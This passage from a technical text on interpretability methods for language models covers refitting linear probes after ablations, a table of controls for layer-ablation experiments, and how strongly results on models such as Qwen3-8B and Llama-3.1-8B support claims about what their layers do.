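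This happened in every case that *Refit the Probe* checked. In one four-layer transformer, a probe had an accuracy of 1.000 before the deletion, and a new probe fitted afterwards had the same accuracy. The paper therefore recommends refitting the probe before interpreting an ablation, and removing more directions if the new probe still works.

On two tasks, tracking whether a count is odd or even and tracking a sequence of permutations, deleting one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting more directions, until no linear probe worked or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone, removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Deleting equally many random directions removed at most 3.9%. The models therefore relied on this information more than the small drops had suggested.

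One training run of the tenth combination, a Mamba model on the odd-or-even task, was an exception. After 23 deletions, no linear probe could recover the answer, yet the model still solved the task. The model apparently did not need the linearly readable information at that layer.

These experiments delete directions from a state, whereas a layer ablation removes a computation, but the advice still applies. After skipping a block, a researcher can fit a new probe to the states above it. If this probe works as well as one fitted to the intact model, the removal did not eliminate the information, and a rise in loss may come from a change in the information's form or from something else the block computed.

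Attention weights have a similar limitation. In the full-depth model from the SPEED experiments, attention from generated tokens to the prompt on reasoning tasks was highest in layer 1 and most concentrated on particular prompt tokens in layer 14. Reasoning scores still fell sharply with a cut at layer 16, which includes both layers. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* treats such measurements as a guide for choosing a cut, not as causal evidence.

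### Controls for a layer ablation

Each control in the table tests a different explanation for the result.

| Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| Skip equally long blocks elsewhere | Removing any block of this length does as much harm |
| Use a second fill | The loss comes from the first fill's keys and values |
| Restore exact states, keys or values | The damage comes from another part of the computation |
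| Add noise of the same size as the change | Any disturbance this large does as much harm |
| Run the intact model through the ablation code | The code changes the output by itself |
| Hold later layers' additions at their intact values | Self-repair hides the removed layers' contribution |
| Repeat on other prompts and models | The result is peculiar to one text, task or model |

The effect of a removal has to be compared with the effect of other removals of the same size. In the bracket experiments from *Refit the Probe*, deleting 100 of a state's 128 dimensions at random removed 31% to 64% of the accuracy above chance, so a large drop after deleting 100 chosen dimensions is weak evidence that those dimensions are necessary. In the transformer, deleting 32 chosen directions removed 83% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for 32 random ones. Similarly, a researcher who claims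 that one 8-layer block in a 32-layer model is special should show the added loss from removing each of the other 24 blocks of that length.

For the noise control, let $\delta_i$ be the change that skipping the block causes in the state above it at position $i$. The experimenter runs the block normally and then adds a random vector of the same length:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert\delta_i\rVert\,\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\epsilon\rVert}.$$

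If a random change of the same size raises the loss as much as the ablation does, the result may reflect only the size of the disturbance. If it raises the loss much less, the direction of the change matters. However, a random vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions may mostly point in directions that don't affect later layers, which makes this a weak control. *Refit the Probe* used a stricter version, comparing the probe's direction with random directions along which the states varied by a similar amount. Deleting any of those random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.4%.

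Restoring exact states for selected tokens may improve results simply because more tokens are run in full. To separate the effect of this extra computation from the effect of choosing particular tokens, Johnston and Smith also tested the same number of random tokens and, separately, extended the exact stretch at the end of the prompt by that number.

Running the intact model through the modified code can catch errors that would otherwise look like effects of the ablation. On Qwen3.8-27B, Johnston and Smith checked that their software gave byte-identical results to the original program when the fill was turned off. That check doesn't cover code that runs only during an ablation. For instance, standard software for Pythia returns the last layer's state after the final normalisation, while an ablation usually changes the state before it. Reading a state and writing it back unchanged would expose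 this mismatch, because the output should stay the same.

Repeating the experiment also helps when several layers have nearly equal effects. On the bracket task, the four-layer models in *Refit the Probe* had perfect probe accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so the best layer varied between training runs. For one model, it was sometimes layer 2 and sometimes layer 3. Deleting the probe's direction removed 12% to 14% of the accuracy above chance at one of these layers and none at the other. A researcher who names a single critical layer should therefore report how close the results were at the other layers.

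### Three claims and what their evidence supports

When every prompt token except the last skipped the top third of Qwen3-8B's layers with the identity fill, the model found as many distant facts as before, but its loss on key tokens rose by 0.255 nats. The claim "Qwen3-8B doesn't need its top third of layers to represent the context" leaves out this rise in loss. It would be more accurate to say that Qwen3-8B can retrieve distant facts from prompts of 8K to 32K tokens when the prompt skips these layers, but predicts some context-dependent tokens less well.

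When SPEED removed the prompt's keys and values from the top quarter of the layers in a trained Llama-3.1-8B, the model's HotpotQA score fell from 55.4 to 37.5. Training the model for this restriction brought the score back to 55.4. Llama-3.1-8B therefore relies on these keys and values after ordinary fine-tuning, but it can learn to answer the same questions without them, so the fall doesn't show that answering questions about a document requires them.

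Nepal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B solves far fewer mathematics problems when layer 23 is removed at every position. Removing any other layer damaged mathematics less, and removing layer 23 damaged trivia much less. These results don't establish that layer 23 does the arithmetic, because it might instead prepare the numbers for later tokens or supply something that other layers need for the calculation. Skipping the layer only at earlier tokens, and then only at the position where the model predicts the next token, would show whether the model needs it to represent the problem or to make the prediction.
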